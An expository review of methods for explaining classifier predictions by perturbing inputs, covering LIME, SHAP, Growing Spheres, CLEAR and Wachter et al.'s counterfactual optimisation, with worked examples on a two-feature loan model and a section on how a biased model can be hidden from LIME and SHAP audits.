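# Optimised perturbations for contrastive and counterfactual explanations

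## Explaining a prediction by changing its input

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by changing the model's input and observing the effect on its output. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. This tells the applicant something definite about the decision without describing the inside of the model, which may hold millions of numbers. Wachter and her colleagues hoped that such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

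The hard part is choosing which change to make. Even a form with twenty entries can be altered in more ways than anyone could try, and most of those changes are uninformative or absurd.

### Classifiers, scores and access

Most of the models explained this way are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of features, such as a person's income and savings or the brightness of every pixel in an image, and assigns the input to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually computes a score for each class, often a probability, and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Explaining a prediction by changing its input largely means finding where this boundary lies relative to that input.

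A very small loan model will serve as an example throughout. It has two features, income x1 and savings x2, both standardised, so that 0 stands for the average applicant and 1 for one standard deviation above the average. The model computes

z = 2·x1 + x2 − 2

and approves the loan when z is above 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability of approval, with z = 0 corresponding to one half. Applicant A sits at (0, 0), average in both respects. For A the score is z = −2 and the approval probability about 0.12, so the model refuses. Applicant B sits at (2, 1), where z = 3 and the probability is about 0.95, and gets the loan. A would like to know what would have had to be different. B might wonder how much of that income and those savings the approval really rests on.

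Anyone who can see the formula can work out both answers by hand, but outsiders rarely see it, and real models are rarely so simple. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, distinguishes methods that need a model's complete internals, methods that need its gradients, and methods that need only its prediction function. A gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes as each feature rises. In the loan model, the gradient of z is 2 for income and 1 for savings at every point. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, but standard software computes it automatically for anyone who has the network. Below, "full access" means having at least the gradients, and "query access" means only being able to send inputs and read the outputs.

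Explaining a model through queries alone lets its owner keep the inner details private. It also works for models such as random forests and boosted trees, whose scores change in jumps and therefore have no useful gradient. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) reported in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* that experts in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and utilities asked for a method that could explain a model on their private cloud using only queries. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that methods that don't look inside the model are easier to carry from one kind of model to another, but have less information to work with than methods that do.

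### Perturbations and the explanations they yield

A perturbation δ is a change added to the original input x0, giving the modified input x0 + δ. For numbers, this is ordinary addition. Addition has no meaning for categories such as occupation, so *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines the change as replacing the old category with the new one.

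One use of perturbations is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input. The explainer collects the original model's outputs for many perturbed copies of x0 and fits, say, a weighted sum of a few features to them. The user then reads the surrogate's weights instead of examining the original model's workings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known example of this method. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between how simple the surrogate is, how closely it imitates the model, and how wide a region of inputs it covers. Improving one usually makes another worse, so a simple surrogate can imitate the model more closely when it covers a smaller region.

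A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, that the model classifies differently. It does not rely on an imitation of the model. Artelt and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest change that produces the wanted output, where size is usually measured as a distance. In practice, most methods find a change that works but cannot guarantee that no smaller one exists. Several different changes may also produce the same output. An applicant might get a different decision by changing income, savings or both, and Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several such options.

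Their definition also holds every other variable constant, which makes a counterfactual poor advice about what to change in real life. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, point out that a higher income usually comes with a new position and more years of experience, and so with a higher age, which may also be a feature. By the time someone reaches the recommended income, their other features may no longer match the values the explanation assumed.

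An adversarial example is an image with a change too slight for people to see that still makes a classifier assign the wrong label. Wachter and colleagues observed that finding the smallest such change amounts to finding a counterfactual. Unlike an attacker, who wants the change to go unnoticed, someone explaining a prediction wants people to notice the change and understand it, so a small distance between the original and changed inputs cannot be the only requirement.

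The word "contrastive" comes from the study of how people explain things to one another. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concluded that people answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody has mentioned Q. To explain why Elizabeth opened the door, for example, one needs to know whether the alternative was leaving it closed, opening the window, or Michael opening it. A contrastive explanation therefore explains why a model gave one output rather than another. Many researchers use the term interchangeably with "counterfactual explanation". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) rejects this usage, arguing that a counterfactual explores which small changes to an input alter the outcome, whereas a contrastive explanation sets out the difference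 between two outcomes.

Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM use "contrastive explanation" in a narrower, technical sense, to mean a pertinent positive together with a pertinent negative. The pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that suffices to keep the prediction. The pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the prediction, and so must be absent. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms are the pertinent positives, and they fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of chills and mucus, the pertinent negatives, points to flu. Applying either notion to a model requires choosing a value that represents absence for each feature. This base value might be a black pixel in an image or the median income in a table of applicants.

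A pertinent negative is thus a counterfactual that may only add to the input. A pertinent positive is not a counterfactual, because the stripped-down input has to stay in its original class. A counterfactual would answer applicant A's question, and a pertinent positive would answer applicant B's.

### What makes a change a good one

Four properties recur in nearly every evaluation of counterfactuals, though researchers measure them in different ways.

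A counterfactual is valid if the changed input receives the intended prediction. *FlowCF* (2026), a method for tables that mix numbers and categories, reports validity in the usual way, as the share of explained cases in which the counterfactual flips the model's prediction. This check is especially important for methods like the generator Verma and colleagues mention, which learns from the training data without querying the model, so its outputs might not get the desired label.

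Proximity is how small the change is under a stated distance, most often the sum of the absolute changes or the straight-line distance. The changes have to be rescaled first, because one extra pound of income is hardly comparable to one extra bedroom. Dandl and colleagues use the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by the range of that feature in the data, counts a changed category as 1, and averages over all features. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by a measure of the feature's typical spread. The choice of distance determines which of two counterfactuals is nearer.

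Sparsity is how few features change, regardless of how much each one changes. Adding 3 to a single feature is sparser than adding 1 to each of two features, but it moves the input further. The main argument for considering sparsity as well as distance is that people find short explanations easier to follow.

Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles real data, especially data of the class it moves to. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) calls this property interpretability and explains the need for it with the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Increasing only the number of bedrooms in the input raises the valuation above that threshold. The change is valid and sparse, and the altered house is still fairly close to the data as a whole. But it has the floor area of a cheaper home and looks unlike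 the houses that sell for more than £500,000.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a plausible counterfactual as a draw from the true distribution of inputs in the target class. Nobody knows that distribution, so every measure of plausibility uses a proxy. Dandl and colleagues use the distance to the nearest training examples. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for comparing methods, uses the likelihood of the counterfactual under a separate model of the data. Others train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs inputs, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unusual input. These proxies can be wrong in different ways, so plausibility scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

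Improving one property can also worsen another. Dandl and colleagues note that sparse changes tend to be small, but that an input close to the original tends to receive a similar prediction, which makes validity harder to achieve. Van Looveren and Klaise often had to give up sparsity to gain plausibility, because a convincing expensive house differs from a cheap one in more than the number of bedrooms. *FlowCF* computes proximity and sparsity over the valid counterfactuals only. This is sensible, since the size of a failed change is of little interest, but it means that a method that fails on the hard cases, far from the boundary, can show a better average distance than a method that solves them. A proximity score therefore means little without the validity score.

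### Two senses of fidelity

Fidelity is how well the claims in an explanation hold when someone checks them on the model itself. For a surrogate, it is the degree to which its predictions match those of the original, and the match can be very bad. Wachter and colleagues drew a winding curve of scores over a single variable and fitted straight lines to it around one point, over wider and narrower ranges. They then supposed that a person wanted to lower the score to −10. The line that matched the curve exactly at that point predicted a score of −10 at a value of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Another line predicted it near 0.9, which is a local peak of the curve, and two more were flat, which suggested that no score except 0 was possible. A counterfactual search for a score of −10 gave the value 2.15.

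They built the example to make surrogates fail, and it applies a local description to a distant point. They also conceded that the two kinds of explanation are generally incomparable, since someone who wants to know the slope of the curve at the starting point can't get it from the number 2.15. The example does show that a user who sees only the surrogate can't see its errors.

A valid counterfactual has no such gap, because someone has run the model on x0 + δ and seen the new class. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore consider every valid counterfactual to have full local fidelity by construction, but they also show that valid counterfactuals can differ greatly. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and used three search methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. One image was almost indistinguishable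 from the original 9, the second looked like an adversarial example, and the third resembled a real 7. All three are valid counterfactuals, so fidelity in this sense provides no way to choose among them.

The best-looking image came from a method that searched with the help of a second model, which had learned what digits look like, so the image's appearance may owe more to that model than to the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues reserve the word "faithfulness" for a stricter requirement, that the counterfactual agree with what the classifier itself has learned about the data.

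A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race. But because a counterfactual checks only a single point, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether race mattered. As Wachter and colleagues warn, another counterfactual for the same person might have changed it.

### Queries, gradient steps and seconds

Researchers report the number of queries, gradient steps or seconds needed to find an explanation. A query is one input sent to the model and one set of scores returned. A gradient step is one update of δ in the direction given by the gradient. The number of seconds depends on the machine used.

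The number of queries needed for each gradient step depends on the explainer's access to the model. With full access, software computes the gradient directly. With only query access, the explainer has to approximate it from the model's outputs at nearby points, which is called zeroth-order gradient estimation. The simplest method raises and lowers each feature slightly and compares the scores, which takes two queries per feature. The loan model therefore needs four queries per step. Van Looveren and Klaise counted 1,568 per step for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and a search may take hundreds or thousands of steps.

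Running time does not reliably rise with the number of gradient steps either. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, all run with full access to the model, one version of the search averaged 497 gradient steps and 2.31 seconds, while another with fewer terms to compute averaged 777 steps but only 1.93 seconds. When a model is behind a remote service that charges for every call, the number of queries may matter more than steps or running time.

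However many times the model can be queried, someone has to choose which inputs to test. For applicant A, one could draw several thousand random variations of income and savings, record the model's predictions and look for a pattern. This gives a rough picture of how the model behaves for inputs near A's, but may not include the change A wants to hear about. Alternatively, one could define what makes a change good and have an algorithm search for one, though it may find a change that is valid but tiny and meaningless.

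## Random perturbations and local surrogate models, from 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the surrogate method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It needs only query access, works on text, images and tables, and produces a short list of features with a weight for each.

### From random samples to feature weights

LIME starts by drawing random perturbations δ and applying each one to the original input x0. For text, a perturbation deletes random words. For images, it greys out random patches of similar neighbouring pixels, since changing single pixels would barely affect the prediction. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise to numerical values and redraws categorical values according to their frequency in the training data.

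LIME then queries the model f on every variant and gives each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

w(δ) = exp(−‖δ‖²/σ²)

Here ‖δ‖ is the straight-line length of δ, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. The surrogate g is a weighted sum of features. LIME chooses it to minimise

Σ w(δ)·(f(x0 + δ) − g(x0 + δ))²

over all the samples, while allowing at most K features to have a non-zero coefficient. Trying every set of K features would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pick the K features with the Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. They then refit those K coefficients by ordinary least squares, and the result is the explanation.

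The LIME package's documentation gives defaults of 5,000 samples for tables and 1,000 for images. For tables, the default σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. On a laptop, 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds, but explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes. Most of this time is spent running the model. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the only effective way to speed LIME up is therefore to send fewer queries, which makes its explanations less consistent.

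A list of weights can reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, even if we don't know the smallest change that would flip a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

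SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also perturbs by sampling. Its model-agnostic version, Kernel SHAP, picks random subsets of features, replaces their values with values from a background dataset, and fits a linear surrogate to the resulting outputs. It weights the samples using a rule from game theory, which makes the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction over the background data. Each contribution measures the effect of knowing a feature's actual value compared with not knowing it, so it can't be used to work out how an extra £5,000 of income would change the prediction.

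### What the samples miss

Suppose LIME adds standard normal noise to applicant A's income and savings. The loan score z then has a mean of −2 and a variance of 5, so about 19% of the samples, or roughly 930 out of 5,000, get the loan. Around 30 of these lie within one unit of A. The nearest point where the decision flips is (0.8, 0.4), at a distance of 2/√5, or about 0.89. With two features, random sampling covers the important region well enough.

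The surrogate is less accurate. The package normally sorts each numerical feature into quartiles first, but if it uses the raw numbers and the default kernel width, the fitted line is about

approval probability = 0.18 + 0.23·x1 + 0.12·x2

This correctly gives income twice the weight of savings. But the line reaches one half only when income rises by about 1.4, or savings by about 2.7, whereas the model reaches it with rises of 1 and 2. The model's probability climbs increasingly steeply between A and the boundary, which a straight line cannot reproduce.

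Applicant B has a different problem, because the package by default centres its noise on the average of the training data. A happens to be at that average, so B's explanation would come from samples scattered around A. The textbook chapter *LIME* calls this problematic, but adds that centring on the average makes the samples more likely to include different predictions. If the package is set to centre the noise on the applicant instead, about 9% of B's samples are refused.

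If we add 98 features that the loan model ignores, the noise still flips A's prediction 19% of the time, and the nearest flip is still 0.89 away. But every sample now changes a hundred features, so a typical one lies √100 = 10 units from A. The chance that a given sample falls within one unit is below 1 in 10^79. The default kernel width grows to 7.5, more than eight times the distance to the boundary. Narrowing it to 1 would give a typical sample a weight of about 4 × 10^−44, leaving nothing to fit. Five thousand samples can still show that income and savings matter more than the other features, but they contain almost no information about the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

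### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws new samples on each run, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. To test this, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on breast-cancer data with 30 features and explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples and asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

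They also compared pairs of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs, the average index for the top five features was 0.59. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 times), it was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Even the most important feature usually changed from run to run.

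*DLIME* (2019) found that LIME gave different explanations for the same case even with 5,000 samples, the default for tables, so the problem isn't limited to samples of 1,000. The paper replaced the random samples with a cluster of real training examples, which makes the result the same every time. Zhou and colleagues observe that this requires the training data and works less well where few examples lie nearby.

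Their remedy, S-LIME, keeps the random samples. When two features are candidates for the next place in the explanation, S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of samples would probably rank them in the same order. If not, it draws more samples. This raised the index for the top five to 0.85 on the breast-cancer data and to 1.0 and 0.78 for the two sepsis patients, with a limit of 10,000 samples in the first experiment and 100,000 in the second.

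More samples make the explanation repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear model with a few features can approximate their sepsis network at all. More samples also don't settle the choice of kernel width. The textbook chapter *LIME* has a one-feature example in which different widths make the feature's effect positive, negative or zero. The chapter's only advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

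### Hiding a racist model from LIME and SHAP

Random noise also ignores the relationships between features, so many samples are unlike anything in the real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how the owner of a discriminatory model could exploit this. They imagined a company that must give a regulator query access to its model and expects the regulator to use LIME or SHAP.

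The company combines three models: the biased model it wants to use, a harmless model that ignores race and sex, and a detector trained to tell real records from perturbed ones. The system returns the biased model's prediction when the detector classifies an input as real, and the harmless model's prediction otherwise. Real applicants therefore face discrimination, while the explainer mostly receives predictions from the harmless model.

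Slack and colleagues built such systems for three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 American communities and their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. When the harmless model relied on a single feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every held-out case in the COMPAS and crime data and for 91% of the German applicants. In one COMPAS explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and a made-up feature got 0.42 instead.

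SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of crime cases and 85% of German cases. When the harmless model used two features, the share fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for crime. Hiding the bias from SHAP also interfered with the discrimination, as the systems built against SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for those built against LIME.

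The attack depends on a good detector, and a system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. LIME did not misrepresent the outputs it received, but even a surrogate that matched them perfectly would not have shown the regulator the discrimination, because it occurred only on inputs that LIME rarely tested.

### Growing Spheres: a random search for the nearest flip

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) kept the random sampling but dropped the surrogate. Its algorithm, Growing Spheres, looks for the nearest counterfactual and needs no training data or knowledge of the model.

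The search begins with random points in a small ball around x0. If any of them flips the prediction, the algorithm halves the radius and samples again, until none of the sampled points does. It then samples from thin shells further and further out, stops at the first shell where a point flips the prediction, and keeps the flipped point closest to x0. To make the change sparse, it restores the least-changed feature to its original value and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays flipped.

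For applicant A, the search would end close to (0.8, 0.4). Savings have changed less than income, so the algorithm tries restoring them first. That lowers the score to −0.4 and the loan is refused again, so the algorithm stops and reports both changes. Raising income alone by 1 would also have worked. Laugel and colleagues measure a change by its length plus a penalty for each altered feature, which they set to 1 in their experiments. By that measure, the income-only change totals 2 and the reported one about 2.9. The algorithm misses the income-only change because it can restore features but never adjusts the others to compensate.

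The search can take millions of queries. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell and set both the initial radius and the shell thickness to 0.001. With these settings, the search would need nearly nine million queries to reach the boundary of the standardised loan model, though a thickness of 0.1 would reduce that to fewer than 100,000. With the 98 irrelevant features added, few random directions lead towards the boundary, so the search would typically find its first flip more than twice as far away as the nearest one. Some irrelevant features would probably also remain in the answer, because the clean-up stops at the first feature it can't restore.

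In their tests, they explained a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be widely shared. The model expected an article about the White House hiring programmers to be unpopular. Two changes were enough to reverse the prediction, 2,016 more shares for the least popular article it referred to and 913 more for the top articles on its keywords. Across 11,893 test articles, 80% needed changes to nine features or fewer, and none needed more than 17.

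On images of handwritten 8s and 9s, the changes fell mostly in the bottom left, where the two digits differ. But the altered images were not proper digits, and Laugel and colleagues thought that a person would probably still read one supposed 8 as a noisy 9. They accepted this because they wanted to learn about the classifier, even from absurd inputs. The search guarantees validity and is designed for proximity but, as with adversarial examples, nothing in it favours plausibility.

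### Surrogates fitted closer to the boundary

Other researchers kept the surrogate and changed which samples it learns from. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, began with a stricter test of fidelity. Their system, CLEAR, changes one feature at a time until the prediction flips and records the size of the change. It then calculates the change the surrogate would have predicted. The fidelity error is the gap between the two. By this test, the line fitted to applicant A's samples has errors of about 0.4 for income and 0.7 for savings, both above the paper's limit of 0.25.

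To fit its own surrogate, CLEAR queries the model on 50,000 random inputs and keeps about 200 close to x0. It takes equal numbers from three ranges of the model's score, so the sample includes points on both sides of the boundary. The regression may include squares and products of features, and must match the model's score at x0 exactly. CLEAR can also add the flips it found earlier to the sample, with ten times the normal weight. The table gives the share of single-feature flips that each method predicted to within 0.25.

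| Method | Adult income | Iris flowers | Pima diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR, flips not added | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, flips added | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

The last row favours CLEAR, because its surrogate was trained on the same flips it was then tested on. The middle row is the fairer comparison, and the difference is still large. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that LIME was never meant to predict flips, but their results also show that the usual checks can be misleading. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates put over 94% of the test cases in the right class but located only 12% of the flips. CLEAR took 40 to 80 minutes to explain 100 predictions. It also considers changes to only one feature at a time, so for applicant A it would never test the nearest flip at (0.8, 0.4).

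*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) addresses a different problem: LIME's samples may contain hardly any examples of the other class. CLIMAX widens the noise until every class appears, then balances the classes by duplicating samples from the rarer ones or by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions and drawing more samples from it. For applicant A, this would raise the share of approvals from 19% to about half.

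CLIMAX also replaces the linear regression with a logistic one. One version fits a linear function to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's probability. For the loan model, this logarithm is exactly z, so the surrogate would recover the coefficients 2 and 1 and put the boundary in the right place. For a neural network, the logarithm would rarely be exactly linear in the inputs.

In tests on four medical and radar datasets, with 20 runs for each of ten cases, CLIMAX chose more consistent features than LIME, BayLIME and S-LIME. The comparison with S-LIME is a little unfair because Nanavati and Prasad let it draw only 1.5 times its initial number of samples, whereas Zhou and colleagues had allowed 10 or 100 times. Nanavati and Prasad also did not measure how far the surrogate's boundary was from the model's, so it is unclear whether balanced classes help with the problem that CLEAR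 exposed.

In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) fill hidden patches of an image from a generated image of the opposite class, such as a healthy version of a diseased chest X-ray, instead of using black pixels. They argue that black pixels can make an image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Later methods extended this idea by drawing all their changes from a learned model of the data.

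### Sampling-based surrogates in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LIME widely and are still working on the same faults. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 citations of the original paper by January 2025 and catalogued nearly fifty variants. Half had no public code, which may be why many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. As a result, nobody can say which variant works best.

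Several recent papers keep the random samples but fit a more flexible surrogate than a linear one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a small neural decision tree and reports higher fidelity than linear surrogates on most of its datasets. *SymTorch* (2026) searches for a short formula, and its surrogates matched the model much more closely than LIME's on eight tabular datasets, with five inputs tested in each. Both papers measure fidelity near the input, but a surrogate with high fidelity there can still misplace the boundary. In one of White and d'Avila Garcez's experiments, CLEAR's regressions explained 97% of the variation in their samples but located only 59% of the flips to within 0.25.

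Instability also persists. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems. Its explanations were very consistent for fault detection, but those for a neural network's energy predictions varied more from run to run, particularly for cases near the dividing line between building types. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs both LIME and Kernel SHAP with only 200 samples per prediction, compared with the LIME package's default of 5,000. *SHLIME* (2025) is a defence against the attack that Slack and colleagues described in 2019.

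LSLIME, one of the variants that Knab and colleagues list, uses Growing Spheres to find the nearest part of the decision boundary before it draws its samples. Its explanation is still a list of weights, but it first has to find a perturbation that changes the model's prediction.

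## The nearest counterfactual as an optimisation problem, 2017

Growing Spheres, published in 2017, samples in random directions to find a nearby input that the model classifies differently. The same year, Wachter and colleagues instead proposed expressing the requirements for a counterfactual as a single function and minimising it with a standard optimiser. If the model has gradients, the optimiser can use them to choose each step.

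### The legal motive

The proposal came out of a debate among legal scholars and computer scientists about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data-protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued, before the regulation began to apply in May 2018, that it did not. The regulation mentions an explanation only once, in Recital 71, which is not binding. Articles 13 to 15 are binding and entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general overview of the system. They also thought that any right would cover only decisions made without human involvement that had legal or similarly serious effects.

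They wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals anyway, after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, and even when a person had taken part in the decision. Companies could do this without revealing trade secrets.

### The objective

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the training labels. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. For a model f, an input x0 and a wanted output y′, they look for the δ that minimises

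λ·(f(x0 + δ) − y′)² + d(δ)

The first term is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output. The second, d(δ), is the size of the change, measured by some distance function. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

When λ is small, the best solution stays close to the original input but misses the target. The search therefore raises λ in steps. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, set this out as an algorithm. It starts from a random input, minimises the objective, and checks whether the output is within a tolerance ε of y′. If not, it increases λ and minimises again.

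Applicant A shows why the search needs a tolerance. Suppose f is the loan score z, the target is 0 (the decision boundary), and d is the sum of the squared changes. The best change for a given λ is

δ = (2λ/(5λ + 1))·(2, 1)

With λ = 1, this is (0.67, 0.33), which gives a score of −0.33. With λ = 10, it is (0.78, 0.39), and the score is −0.04. The score approaches 0 as λ rises but never reaches it, so the model still refuses the loan. A practical search has to aim slightly past the boundary and check the class of the result, or it may report a point just short of the boundary as a counterfactual.

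The loan model has only one minimum for each λ, so the starting point doesn't matter. A neural network's output can rise and fall many times, so the search may get stuck in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the objective worse even though there is a better solution elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result, though the others can serve as alternative explanations. They used Adam, a gradient method for training neural networks, and found that other training methods worked about equally well. Mc Grath and colleagues used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs.

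A poor local minimum can give a misleading explanation. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two changes that would each get a woman a loan. They are identical except that the second also changes her gender, which the model ignores. If she saw only the second, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. Freiesleben therefore reserves the word "counterfactual" for the closest change. Random restarts make the search more likely to find this change, but can't prove that it has.

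### Law students and diabetes patients

For d, Wachter and colleagues recommended the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(δ) = Σ |δk| / MADk

The MAD of income, for example, is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. A few very rich people hardly affect it, but they could greatly increase the standard deviation. The Manhattan distance also tends to produce sparse changes.

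They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A predicted grade of 0 meant an average grade. One black student had a GPA of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28 and a predicted grade of −0.77. The table shows the feature values that would have given this student a predicted grade of 0.

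| Distance | GPA, LSAT and race, with race free to take any value | GPA, LSAT and race, with race limited to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The optimiser treats race as an ordinary number, so it produces meaningless values such as −0.3 and 0.4. Limiting the feature to between 0 and 1 would rule out −0.3 but not 0.4. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. The number of runs doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten such features would take 1,024 runs.

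Fixing the race values exposed a problem with the unscaled distance. It counts a point of GPA the same as a point on the LSAT, although LSAT scores vary far more. The search therefore changed the GPA too much, to 5.3 for this student, 8.4 for another and −1.6 for a third. Scaling the features brought the GPAs back to normal values. The MAD-based distance left the GPA unchanged for all five students in the test, which made the explanations shorter. This student would have had an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 33.5 and a different race. The counterfactual for the other black student also changed race, which is direct evidence that the network used it.

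The second example was a network that estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight features. The target was a risk score of 0.5, and the search kept every feature within the range of the training data. For two patients, changing only the two-hour serum insulin level, to 154.3 and 169.5 respectively, gave a score of 0.51. A third patient needed both an insulin level of 160.5 and a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3.

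These explanations are short, but the first two change a patient's insulin without changing her glucose, which may not be possible in a real body. Wachter and colleagues thought it reasonable to treat features as independent when people check their own records for mistakes, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. A doctor choosing a treatment would need to know how the features influence one another.

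### How the distance decides the answer

Applicant A needs 2 more points of score. One unit of income adds 2 points and one unit of savings adds 1. Under the Manhattan distance, a unit of either feature counts the same, so the smallest change is (1, 0), which raises only income and has a distance of 1.

Minimising the Euclidean distance, or straight-line length, favours several small changes over one large one. The smallest change is now (0.8, 0.4), with a length of 0.89, compared with 1 for changing income alone. Its Manhattan distance is 1.2, also compared with 1 for changing income alone, so the two distances select different changes.

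Dividing by the MAD can produce yet another answer. Suppose a few very high earners account for most of the variation in income, so that its MAD is only 0.3, while the MAD of savings is 0.7. Raising income by 1 has a distance of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Raising savings by 2 has a distance of 2/0.7, or about 2.9, and becomes the nearest counterfactual. The model is the same, but A would hear about savings instead of income. A change is minimal only under a particular distance, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states which distance was used.

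Artelt and Hammer (2019) point out in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* that computing the MAD requires the training data, so query access to the model is not enough. The MAD is also zero whenever more than half of the people share the same value, as often happens with yes-or-no features, and the formula then divides by zero.

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier with known weights requires neither λ nor random restarts. Artelt and Hammer show that minimising the Manhattan distance is a linear programme and minimising the Euclidean distance is a convex quadratic programme. Standard solvers find the true minimum of both. Categorical features make the problem a mixed-integer programme, which is the form Russell used in 2019.

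The choice of distance remains open. Wachter and colleagues offered theirs as a starting point, to be refined for each task. The idea of a closest alternative comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who judged statements about what would have happened by looking at the most similar possible world. Freiesleben notes that Lewis himself considered the vague notion of similarity the weak spot of his theory.

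Mc Grath and colleagues later tried to improve on the MAD by adding a weight for each feature, to favour changing the features that best separate accepted from rejected applications. They explained predictions for 5,000 applications for home-equity credit, each with 22 features, using four kinds of model. With the weights, the explanations changed 11.2% fewer features on average. The kind of model made a much bigger difference. Unweighted explanations changed an average of 1.5 features for boosted trees but 8.9 for a neural network. The weights reduced the network's average to 8.3, which is still a lot for an applicant to take in.

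They also computed counterfactuals for people who had been accepted, to show how far those applicants were from being refused. Applicant B, at (2, 1), has a score of 3, so B's income could fall by 1.5 before B reached the boundary.

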